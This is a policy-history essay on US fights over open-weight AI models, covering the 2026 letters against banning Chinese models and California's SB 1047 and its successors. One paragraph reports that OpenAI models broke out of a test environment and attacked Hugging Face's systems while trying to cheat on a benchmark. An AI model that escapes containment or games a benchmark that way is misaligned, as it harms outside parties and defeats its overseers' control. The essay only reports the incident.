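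Several of these tools would work badly on a published file. The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a listed company. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on it, and anyone can still download its models. Emergency powers exempt informational materials. The ENFORCE Act was meant to get around that exemption, and judges relied on it in 2020 to block Trump's first restrictions on TikTok. Pressure on American companies would probably do more, because a bank or a defence contractor will drop a free model if using it means trouble with a regulator. One of Axios' sources expected this kind of "slower and more durable" squeeze, through purchasing rules and public campaigns.

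Sacks, by then an outside adviser, blamed the leading closed labs, which he said wanted the government to eliminate their competitors. An anonymous source told Axios that such companies or their allies had proposed a way to ban open models to the administration every three to five months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, however, told Axios that he had taken no part in talks about banning Chinese models, and told Fortune (2026) that "having more models is a good thing". Amodei also denied, in a statement on 27 July, that Anthropic had ever sought a ban.

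### Two letters in one week

Two groups wrote to the government in the same week, and some later accounts treat their letters as one. The first letter, dated 22 July, came from the Little Tech Association, a new body named after Andreessen Horowitz's term for start-ups. According to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*, 179 start-ups backed the letter. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, and that they wrote to Trump, Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they said would "function as a tax on intelligence".

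Their letter was the more direct of the two. They argued that they were using Chinese models and wanted to keep using them. Casado had not needed this argument in 2023, when start-ups depended mainly on Meta.

The second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories. Nvidia (2026) preserves the original list, which includes Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X.

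The signatories never mention China, Moonshot or Kimi. They argue that open models spread access to AI, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that no one can control or easily trace them after release. But they say attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability, and closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask for public investment in computing and training data, no "premature restrictions", and narrow laws against unlawful copying that leave ordinary distillation alone.

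A recent incident gave some support to both halves of their safety argument. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), security filters stopped commercial closed models from helping Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used open models that it ran itself. Axios calls the incident a live test of Amodei's warning that nobody can recall open weights. But the models that escaped were OpenAI's, in its own test, so the incident fits the letter's argument at least as well as Amodei's. For open weights, it mainly shows that a model able to do this by accident would be dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted it to. The owners of closed models could solve the defenders' problem by clearing trusted security teams in advance.

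Google and OpenAI did not sign on the first day but did so over the weekend. Signing committed them to little, since the letter places no demands on closed models and leaves open whether it covers Chinese ones. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270. The final version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), still lacks Anthropic but adds Amazon, SpaceX, EleutherAI, the crypto exchange Coinbase, and DoorDash, which House investigators were already questioning about its Chinese models.

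Willison thought the signatories had good reason to worry because of what had just happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). If Anthropic had published the models' weights, it could not have complied, because it would no longer have held the only copies.

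### How the signatories changed after 2023

| | Letters of autumn 2023 | Letters of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Mozilla; Andreessen Horowitz | Microsoft and Nvidia; the Little Tech Association |
| Signatories | Individuals, including academics and critics of large AI companies | Companies and a few non-profits |
| What they feared | Reporting duties, licensing and rules for models of a certain size | Restrictions on Chinese models, or on open models generally |
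| Why open models are safe | Many people can inspect them | Defenders need them, and closed models fail too |
| What they asked for | Less regulation, with few specifics | Public computing and data, and narrow rules on copying |

Microsoft changed its position the most, from favouring licences for AI in 2023 to organising the main letter against restrictions in 2026. Meta, Mistral, Mozilla, Replit and Andreessen Horowitz were represented in both years.

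The 2026 signatories argued more carefully than Andreessen Horowitz had. They wrote only that outsiders can examine how an open model behaves, which is true, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had falsely claimed that researchers had solved the problem of understanding what happens inside a model. But the signatories still relied on the weak comparison with open-source software.

The academics and AI critics who signed Mozilla's statement did not sign the 2026 letter, and neither did the civil-liberties groups that wrote to the Commerce Department in 2024. Microsoft collected signatures from companies and organisations in the technology industry, so their absence doesn't show that they had changed their minds, but it did change the argument. The 2026 letter has a great deal about economic growth and American leadership, and nothing about free speech, privacy from the state or the harm that large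 companies do with AI.

### From August to December 2026

At the start of August, the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies may submit closed models for government review before release, and that the framework does not restrict open models after release. The White House did not plan to publish the text. The exemption also covers Chinese models, since a voluntary scheme can't bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

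In Congress, the Republican Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August, and a House subcommittee approved it five days later. The bill would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and remove obstacles to their use, according to his office (*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The department would also study models from hostile countries for censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American ones, but the bill would not restrict anyone.

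NTIA had looked for dangers in every open model, but Evans's bill covers weapons only when the developer is foreign, although safeguards can be removed just as easily from American models. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January, and Evans won't be able to reintroduce it because the Democrat Manny Rutinel won the seat in November.

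By now, support for open models was hard to separate from alarm about Chinese ones. The office of Sen. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. This looks like the figure Andreessen Horowitz had used to argue for American open models, but the firm's 80% referred only to developers who build with open-source tools, a much smaller group. Without that qualification, a figure used to promote open weights had become an argument for government action against Chinese models, which are most of the open models people use.

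The House chairmen, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published their report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. Of its 12 recommendations, Smalley highlights an American open-weight initiative, a standard for model provenance, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The chairmen did not propose banning Chinese models for ordinary businesses or limiting what Americans may publish.

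They had stronger evidence of danger than anyone had given NTIA. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a National Institute of Standards and Technology finding that Zhipu's latest model is the best at hacking of any open-weight model so far. It also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are a documented harm, but they don't settle the marginal risk, because the attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

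Under NTIA's scheme, the government had collected and evaluated the evidence and might now be expected to act. The chairmen's proposed action depended on where a model came from, so a power company could still use an American model with the same abilities in its control room.

By the start of December, no ban had followed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation. The Commerce Department has continued to restrict hardware. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on 15 November to stop restricted countries from using advanced American chips through data centres elsewhere (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Industry is still lobbying, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade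 group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The chairmen will lose their posts in January, when the Democrats take over the House, so others will decide what happens to their recommendations.

### What moved federal policy

Thin evidence of harm best explains why Washington did not restrict open weights in 2023 and 2024. NTIA gave this reason, and the people who most wanted restrictions agreed that existing models were not dangerous enough to justify them. The academics deserve some credit for giving officials a way to express this. The larger campaigns came too late to affect Biden's order, and NTIA already agreed with much of what they told it.

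Thin evidence explains the later years less well. If it had been the main reason all along, officials should have become more willing to restrict open weights as the models improved and attackers began to use them. Instead, federal policy moved from tolerating open models to promoting them. The change of president accounts for part of this, since Trump's advisers disliked most kinds of AI regulation. Rivalry with China explains why the shift took the form of promoting open models. Moolenaar sponsored the ENFORCE Act in 2024, then co-wrote a 2026 report recommending that the government help build American open models. He was as worried about China as before, but Chinese companies had by then overtaken American ones in open models, and controls on American weights no longer addressed his concern.

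The coalition influenced policy most clearly through the people it placed in government. Krishnan and Sacks were in a position to stop the 2025 proposals, and Axios names Krishnan's departure as one reason that talk of a ban returned in 2026. This is better evidence of the coalition's influence than any of the letters. If Trump had appointed only China hawks, some of the four proposals might well have gone through.

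The July letters are harder to credit with an effect on policy. Sacks was attacking the idea of a ban before either appeared. On the day of the second letter, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration was already separating ordinary distillation from industrial-scale theft, which is nearly the distinction the signatories asked for. The letters did show officials how many American companies would object, including customers of Chinese models, of whom there were very few in 2023. A ban would now cost businesses like DoorDash and Airbnb money, which probably protects open weights more reliably than the arguments do, at least until a serious attack makes that cost seem acceptable.

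## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

While federal officials were deciding not to restrict published weights, a California bill came closer than any federal proposal to limiting their release. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it in August by about three to one in each house, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill mentioned open models only in a provision creating an advisory committee on them, and none of its duties singled them out. Open developers still saw it as a threat because its requirements applied to everyone who trained a very large model.

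### What the bill required

The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's executive order, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety plan, protect the weights against theft and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to put safeguards in place against "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, or comparably grave harm.

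The state's attorney general could have sued a developer for up to 10% of the model's development cost, and up to 30% for later violations. Companies running very large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers. The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

A developer could avoid most of these duties by certifying that it could rule out dangerous abilities, but it had to decide this before training began. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce calling this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee removed the exemption in June.

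### Why open developers feared it

The April text defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every device in the custody, control or possession of "a person", but didn't specify which person. If it meant the developer, a company that had published its weights could have complied by turning off its own servers, but if it meant anyone, the company could not have complied.

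The bill also made the original developer responsible for what other people did to a model. It defined a "derivative" as any copy of the model, modified or not, or any combination of the model with other software. The developer had to take reasonable measures to stop people from using a derivative to cause critical harm, or from making one that caused it. If someone had trained Meta's weights for ten times as long as Meta had, Meta would still have been responsible for the result.

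This made liability much heavier for open developers than for closed ones, because an open developer's safeguards had to keep working after strangers tampered with them. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, by a researcher who works on open models, argued that this was a bigger problem than the cost of paperwork because it would make organisations more reluctant to publish weights.

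### How the text changed

Wiener amended the bill in early June, the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote parts of it later that month, and a last round of changes followed in August.

| | April | Early June | Late June | August (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or as capable as such a model | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of compute | The same | The same |
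| Further training that makes someone else the developer | None, short of training a new model from scratch | Over 25% of the original compute | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | Copies held by "a person" | Copies held by the developer or a computing cluster, except under a standard public licence | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
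| Yearly statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | The same | The same | No perjury clause |

The early June exception to the shutdown requirement covered a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", which describes the standing licences that come with most open models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that open models had been excused from the safety requirement they were least able to meet.

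The committee dropped the exception because critics found it hard to interpret, and wrote a shorter definition. Its staff assured the open-source community that it could "rest easy", but the new definition put the words "controlled by a developer" only after its mention of derivatives. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that a developer might therefore have to be able to stop the model itself everywhere. This was a fair criticism of the drafting, although the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a court could have reached the result the staff intended. The final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) settled the point by applying the words about control to both the model and its derivatives.

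The fine-tuning threshold was harder to set. The committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through further training of up to nearly a third of the original compute. They noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4, according to a leak, trained on 13 trillion, or 65 million times as many. Under the threshold, the developer therefore remained responsible for changes that a hobbyist could afford to make. The committee kept the number anyway and let officials revise it from 2027.

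The August changes, which Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which officials could not change. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" of safety that earlier versions had required. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that led to harm or an imminent threat, and a developer would be responsible only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm.

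### What would still have been hard for an open developer

The final bill solved the shutdown problem but still forbade developers to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. The required tests had to account for later modification, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. The developer of a very large open model would therefore have had to assess it with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss a year later.

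Under SB 1047, a developer could have published a model that was harmless even with its safeguards removed. If the model was dangerous without them, only a closed developer might still have met the bill's requirements, by pointing to its control over users. Meta could not have used Llama's licence to shift liability to users, because the bill made such clauses void.

Meyer and Tsang, in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, a law firm's reading of the final text, also found it unclear whether a developer "controls" a model it has released to the public. Nor was it clear to them what protection against "unsafe post-training modifications" would be enough for a model that people are supposed to modify.

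SB 1047's final definition of a derivative may have helped open developers by accident, because it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The drafters probably meant only to spare small companies that fine-tune models. Read literally, though, the definition excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few hundred dollars. A court might not have let Meta rely on this reading, because the bill also made developers answer for harm that the original model materially enabled and required them to test for modifications of every kind.

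Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* compares the developer to a truck manufacturer. People sometimes turn trucks into bombs, and a manufacturer that had to certify that this wouldn't happen might have to stop making trucks. Like the comparison with Tornado Cash, this one works only for tools that are no more dangerous than ordinary ones. The article also asks whether Meta could have defended itself in court by showing that its model prevented more cyberattacks than it helped carry out. The bill's final text didn't answer that question, and the author expected a cautious lawyer to advise against publishing the model.

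### Llama 3.1 against the threshold

Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, while the Assembly was considering the bill. The model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold but only 38% of California's. Understanding AI estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $100 million, which implies a cost of about $38 million for Llama's training run. The model was therefore below both the compute and cost thresholds in the California bill, which would have imposed no duties on it.

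Andreessen Horowitz's letter nevertheless listed it among at least three existing models that exceeded the bill's limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. That limit applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. No covered model was publicly known at the time, so the limit did not apply to any of the three.

The April version is harder to apply because it also covered models expected to match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and nobody could make that comparison without such a model to test against. Llama 3.1 would probably not have been covered, because it was slightly behind the best closed models, which had used about a tenth as many operations. A model of the same size trained a few years later with better methods might have been covered.

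The main concern was Meta's next model, which would have passed 10^26 FLOP with only 2.6 times as much compute as its predecessor. The previous increase, from Llama 2, had been almost fiftyfold. The $100 million test would have given Meta more room each year as compute became cheaper. If the price fell by 30% a year, for instance, $100 million would buy about twice as much compute after two years (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2), and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer be covered.

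### A startup that fine-tunes a covered model

Suppose that Meta had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of $200 million, and published it while the bill was law. A startup downloads the weights and adapts them to legal work, using 1% of the original compute:

0.01 × 2 × 10^26 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $2 million

The startup would have had no duties as a developer under any version of the bill. Under the April version, its model would have counted as a derivative of Meta's. Under the early June version, it would have become responsible only if it had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of Meta's compute. The final text lowered that threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which was still fifteen times what the startup used and would have cost about $30 million at the same price.

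Andreessen Horowitz wrongly told Wiener that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The July text, which the firm was discussing, counted a modified model as a derivative but put the duties on the developer, a term limited to those who did the initial training or a very large amount of fine-tuning. The firm also argued that many startups had raised more than $100 million, but the threshold applied to the compute cost of a single model, not to the money a company had raised.

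Startups had more reason to worry that the bill would make Meta keep its next model private. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the compute cost, or $20 million for this model, and injured people could also seek damages. That is a modest sum for Meta, but publishing the weights earned it nothing directly, so even a small risk might have changed its mind. The firm's warning that startups might suddenly lose a model if the state ordered a shutdown was true mainly of closed models, since a startup with its own copy of the weights would have been safer.

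### Would developers have gone to prison?

The claim that SB 1047 would send developers to prison came from its perjury clause. Until the bill was amended in August, it required a senior officer to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury, which is punishable in California by up to four years in prison. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* described the earlier text as "arresting researchers for publishing open source models".

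That was false. Perjury means knowingly stating something untrue, so an officer who honestly signed a mistaken certificate would not have committed it. Publishing weights was never a crime under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz made the argument more carefully, conceding that perjury must be wilful but pointing out that officers would have to swear to guesses about the size of future harms. It expected lawyers to tell officers to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless.

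The August text replaced the certificate with a statement of compliance, subject to the existing law on filing false documents with a public agency. From the New World acknowledged the change but said the bill would now fine developers "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company". The fines would have applied only to developers that had spent $100 million on training a model, or over $10 million on fine-tuning one.

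### The supporters

Three organisations co-sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, headed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, supported it mainly because of catastrophic risk. According to Understanding AI, Hendrycks thought there was an 80% chance that powerful AI would threaten humanity's existence in the coming years. Encode Justice, a youth organisation founded by teenagers, made a similar case. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group, wanted CalCompute so that people outside the big companies could take part in AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, this group's wish list was merged with the safety proposals.

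Support from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave SB 1047 scientific authority. Elon Musk's endorsement in late August helped because few people could accuse him of hostility to industry, and his company xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model that March. Hollywood's actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also supported the bill, although its letter to Newsom was mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their work.

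The committee's list of supporters in June also included Gladstone AI, which had urged the federal government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful weights. Open developers had some reason to suspect that part of the coalition would welcome fewer open models. Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a company from releasing a model, that was a sign that someone ought to have stopped it.

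The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had backed Daniel Bernstein's right to publish encryption code, was listed as "support if amended" on SB 1047. In March it had written to endorse the idea of CalCompute (EFF, 2024).

Anthropic moved gradually towards the bill. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such regulation was premature and that the industry should first agree on how to scale up models responsibly. In July the company proposed amendments. On 21 August, after Wiener had accepted many of them, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain of this, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic publishes no weights, so the duties that worried Meta would have affected it very little.

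### The opponents

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the law already punished people who make weapons or attack computers, and that the bill would drive companies out of California. It also said that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening trade between states, since it did not require developers to have any connection with California. It described a shutdown mechanism as a back door that hackers could find, much as critics of weakened encryption had argued. Y Combinator organised a protest by startup founders and invited Wiener to speak at its headquarters. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng spoke after him and said he would not know how to comply with the bill.

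Meta, Google and Microsoft sent lengthy letters to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI wanted the federal government, not the states, to regulate AI safety. These companies' opposition is strong evidence against the common charge that the bill was a plot by the biggest AI companies to shut out competitors.

The open-source groups were more willing to negotiate. On 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face told Wiener that they shared his aims but thought the bill could harm open development. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) welcomed many of the final changes but still opposed the bill, partly on the grounds that nothing in it required officials to update the thresholds "as AI proves safe". In fact, the final text required yearly updates, though it didn't require them to loosen the rules.

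Other opponents would probably have opposed the bill however it was amended. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. In R Street's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, free-market and other groups acknowledged that the bill did not ban any existing open model, but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out.

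Fei-Fei Li of Stanford probably influenced politicians more than any other academic. Li warned in a Fortune commentary on 6 August that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. The bill's loose wording in late June gave the warning some basis, but the final text removed that basis. Astral Codex Ten calls Li's claim false and adds that politicians quoted it without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup.

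Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill rested on little evidence and would hurt open development by making developers liable for downstream use. She and several other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, also opposed the bill, citing Li as an authority. Members of Congress rarely attack a state bill so publicly when the governor is from their own party, and their opposition made a veto politically easier.

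### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) did not mention open models in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September. He accepted that California should act before a catastrophe and that a state-level law might be justified, but he objected to how the bill chose its targets.

Newsom argued that rules based on a model's cost and compute would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used to make critical decisions or handle sensitive data.

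Newsom's point about size has held up well. Three months later DeepSeek published V3, the model behind R1, after training it with about a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold. But his point supports covering more models, including many open ones. The April text had tried to do that with a clause on models of similar performance. Wiener dropped the clause in June after critics complained that it would cover more and more developers, so the bill's opponents had helped create the gap that Newsom criticised. Mowshowitz regretted the loss of the clause at the time.

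His point about use repeats the open-source groups' argument that duties should fall on whoever turns a model into a product. That approach works for hiring software or medical records, but as Astral Codex Ten observes, it doesn't address the fear behind the bill, because terrorists who fine-tune a model to make a weapon won't comply with California's rules on how to use it.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

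On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of expert advisers, including Li. Their report recommended more transparency from developers, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put much of that into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers.

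Developers can comply with SB 53 and still publish their models' weights. The law treats publishing weights as a way of deploying a model, so the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and risks, just as for a closed one. But its security requirement covers only "unreleased" weights, and it doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down or to pass a test before releasing it. According to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, it also doesn't make developers liable for harm done with their models or put duties on people who fine-tune open ones.

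The law lets each company decide what to promise in its framework. But if Meta's framework said that it would not publish a model with certain abilities and Meta published one anyway, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. Alex Bores, the legislator whom Leading the Future later spent millions to defeat, wrote it with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had no shutdown requirement, but it barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included letting others copy or modify the model, so a developer releasing open weights would have faced much the same question about others removing safeguards as under SB 1047.

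Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban. It allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, but it poses little threat to publishers of weights.

### The moratorium and the allies who parted over it

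In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. The ban was a clause in President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have blocked many existing laws on deepfakes and automated decisions, as well as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which had not yet passed. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the clause for the Senate as a condition on federal money for broadband.

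Andreessen Horowitz supported federal pre-emption on the grounds that a startup can't afford to follow fifty different sets of rules. Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also wanted a single national standard. The moratorium on state AI laws had a clear attraction for anyone who cared only about open weights, because the most serious American attempt to restrict their release had come from a state.

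Several of Andreessen Horowitz's allies on open weights opposed the moratorium in Congress. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had signed the March 2024 letter in defence of open models, campaigned against it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who had signed Mozilla's 2023 statement alongside the firm's Anjney Midha, testified against it in the House. R Street had also signed the March 2024 letter, but one of its researchers had proposed a moratorium on AI regulation.

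Their positions were consistent. CDT had been fairly comfortable with rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and the ACLU wanted independent audits. Congress was passing few laws on AI, so the states were the only governments likely to adopt either, and the moratorium would have stopped them. Groups that had agreed about open weights had never agreed about the rest of AI policy, and the moratorium covered both.

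Republicans were divided too. Josh Hawley opposed the moratorium, and so did many Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a weaker five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed, as did others who had been ready to accept it the day before.

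Supporters failed to add a similar clause to the annual defence bill that autumn. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. Under the order, states that kept such laws could lose some broadband money. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios were to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

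The order could not cancel any state law, which only Congress or a court can do. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after the order, and SB 53 came into force two weeks after that. The order also required Trump's officials to identify state laws that forced developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Civil-liberties groups had used that amendment to defend the right to publish weights. It could now be used against transparency laws, including ones that CDT had thought could survive if they covered only undisputed facts.

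### How much the opponents changed

The amendments to SB 1047 are better evidence of open-source developers' influence than anything in Brussels or Washington. The committee's staff wrote that they had changed the shutdown clause because it had caused "constant consternation" among these developers, and Calvin listed the fine-tuning minimum under the heading "Open-source". The bill's authors had reason to present themselves as flexible, but they did change the text.

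The opponents don't deserve all the credit for these changes. Wiener had said before the June changes that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, so on this point the opponents got him to put his stated meaning into the bill. Mowshowitz, a supporter, had suggested a fix much like the 25% rule for fine-tuning. The critic Dean Ball noted in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that many of the August changes came from Anthropic, which sells a closed model.

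The veto has too many possible causes to be credited to any one group. Astral Codex Ten blames rich investors, particularly Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. But it offers no direct evidence that they decided the matter, and its sources had just lost the fight over the bill. Ball had explained months earlier that the legislature sometimes passes bills, even unanimously, expecting the governor to stop them. Newsom was also under pressure from Pelosi, the Chamber of Commerce and most of the large AI companies, all of whom would have opposed the bill even if open models had not existed.

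One sign that the argument about openness reached Newsom came on 17 September, twelve days before the veto, when he told a technology conference that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". His veto message did not mention this concern. He may have thought that the August amendments had dealt with it, or that an objection about model size would sound less like a favour to industry.

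The clearest change came later, when neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act included any of the duties that open developers had fought in 2024. The open-source groups may have benefited from other people's lobbying, since Wiener needed Newsom's signature and closed-model companies disliked liability as much as Meta did. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without the hesitation it had shown a year earlier. Andreessen Horowitz still objected that SB 53 regulated how companies develop models, and kept asking Congress to override the states.
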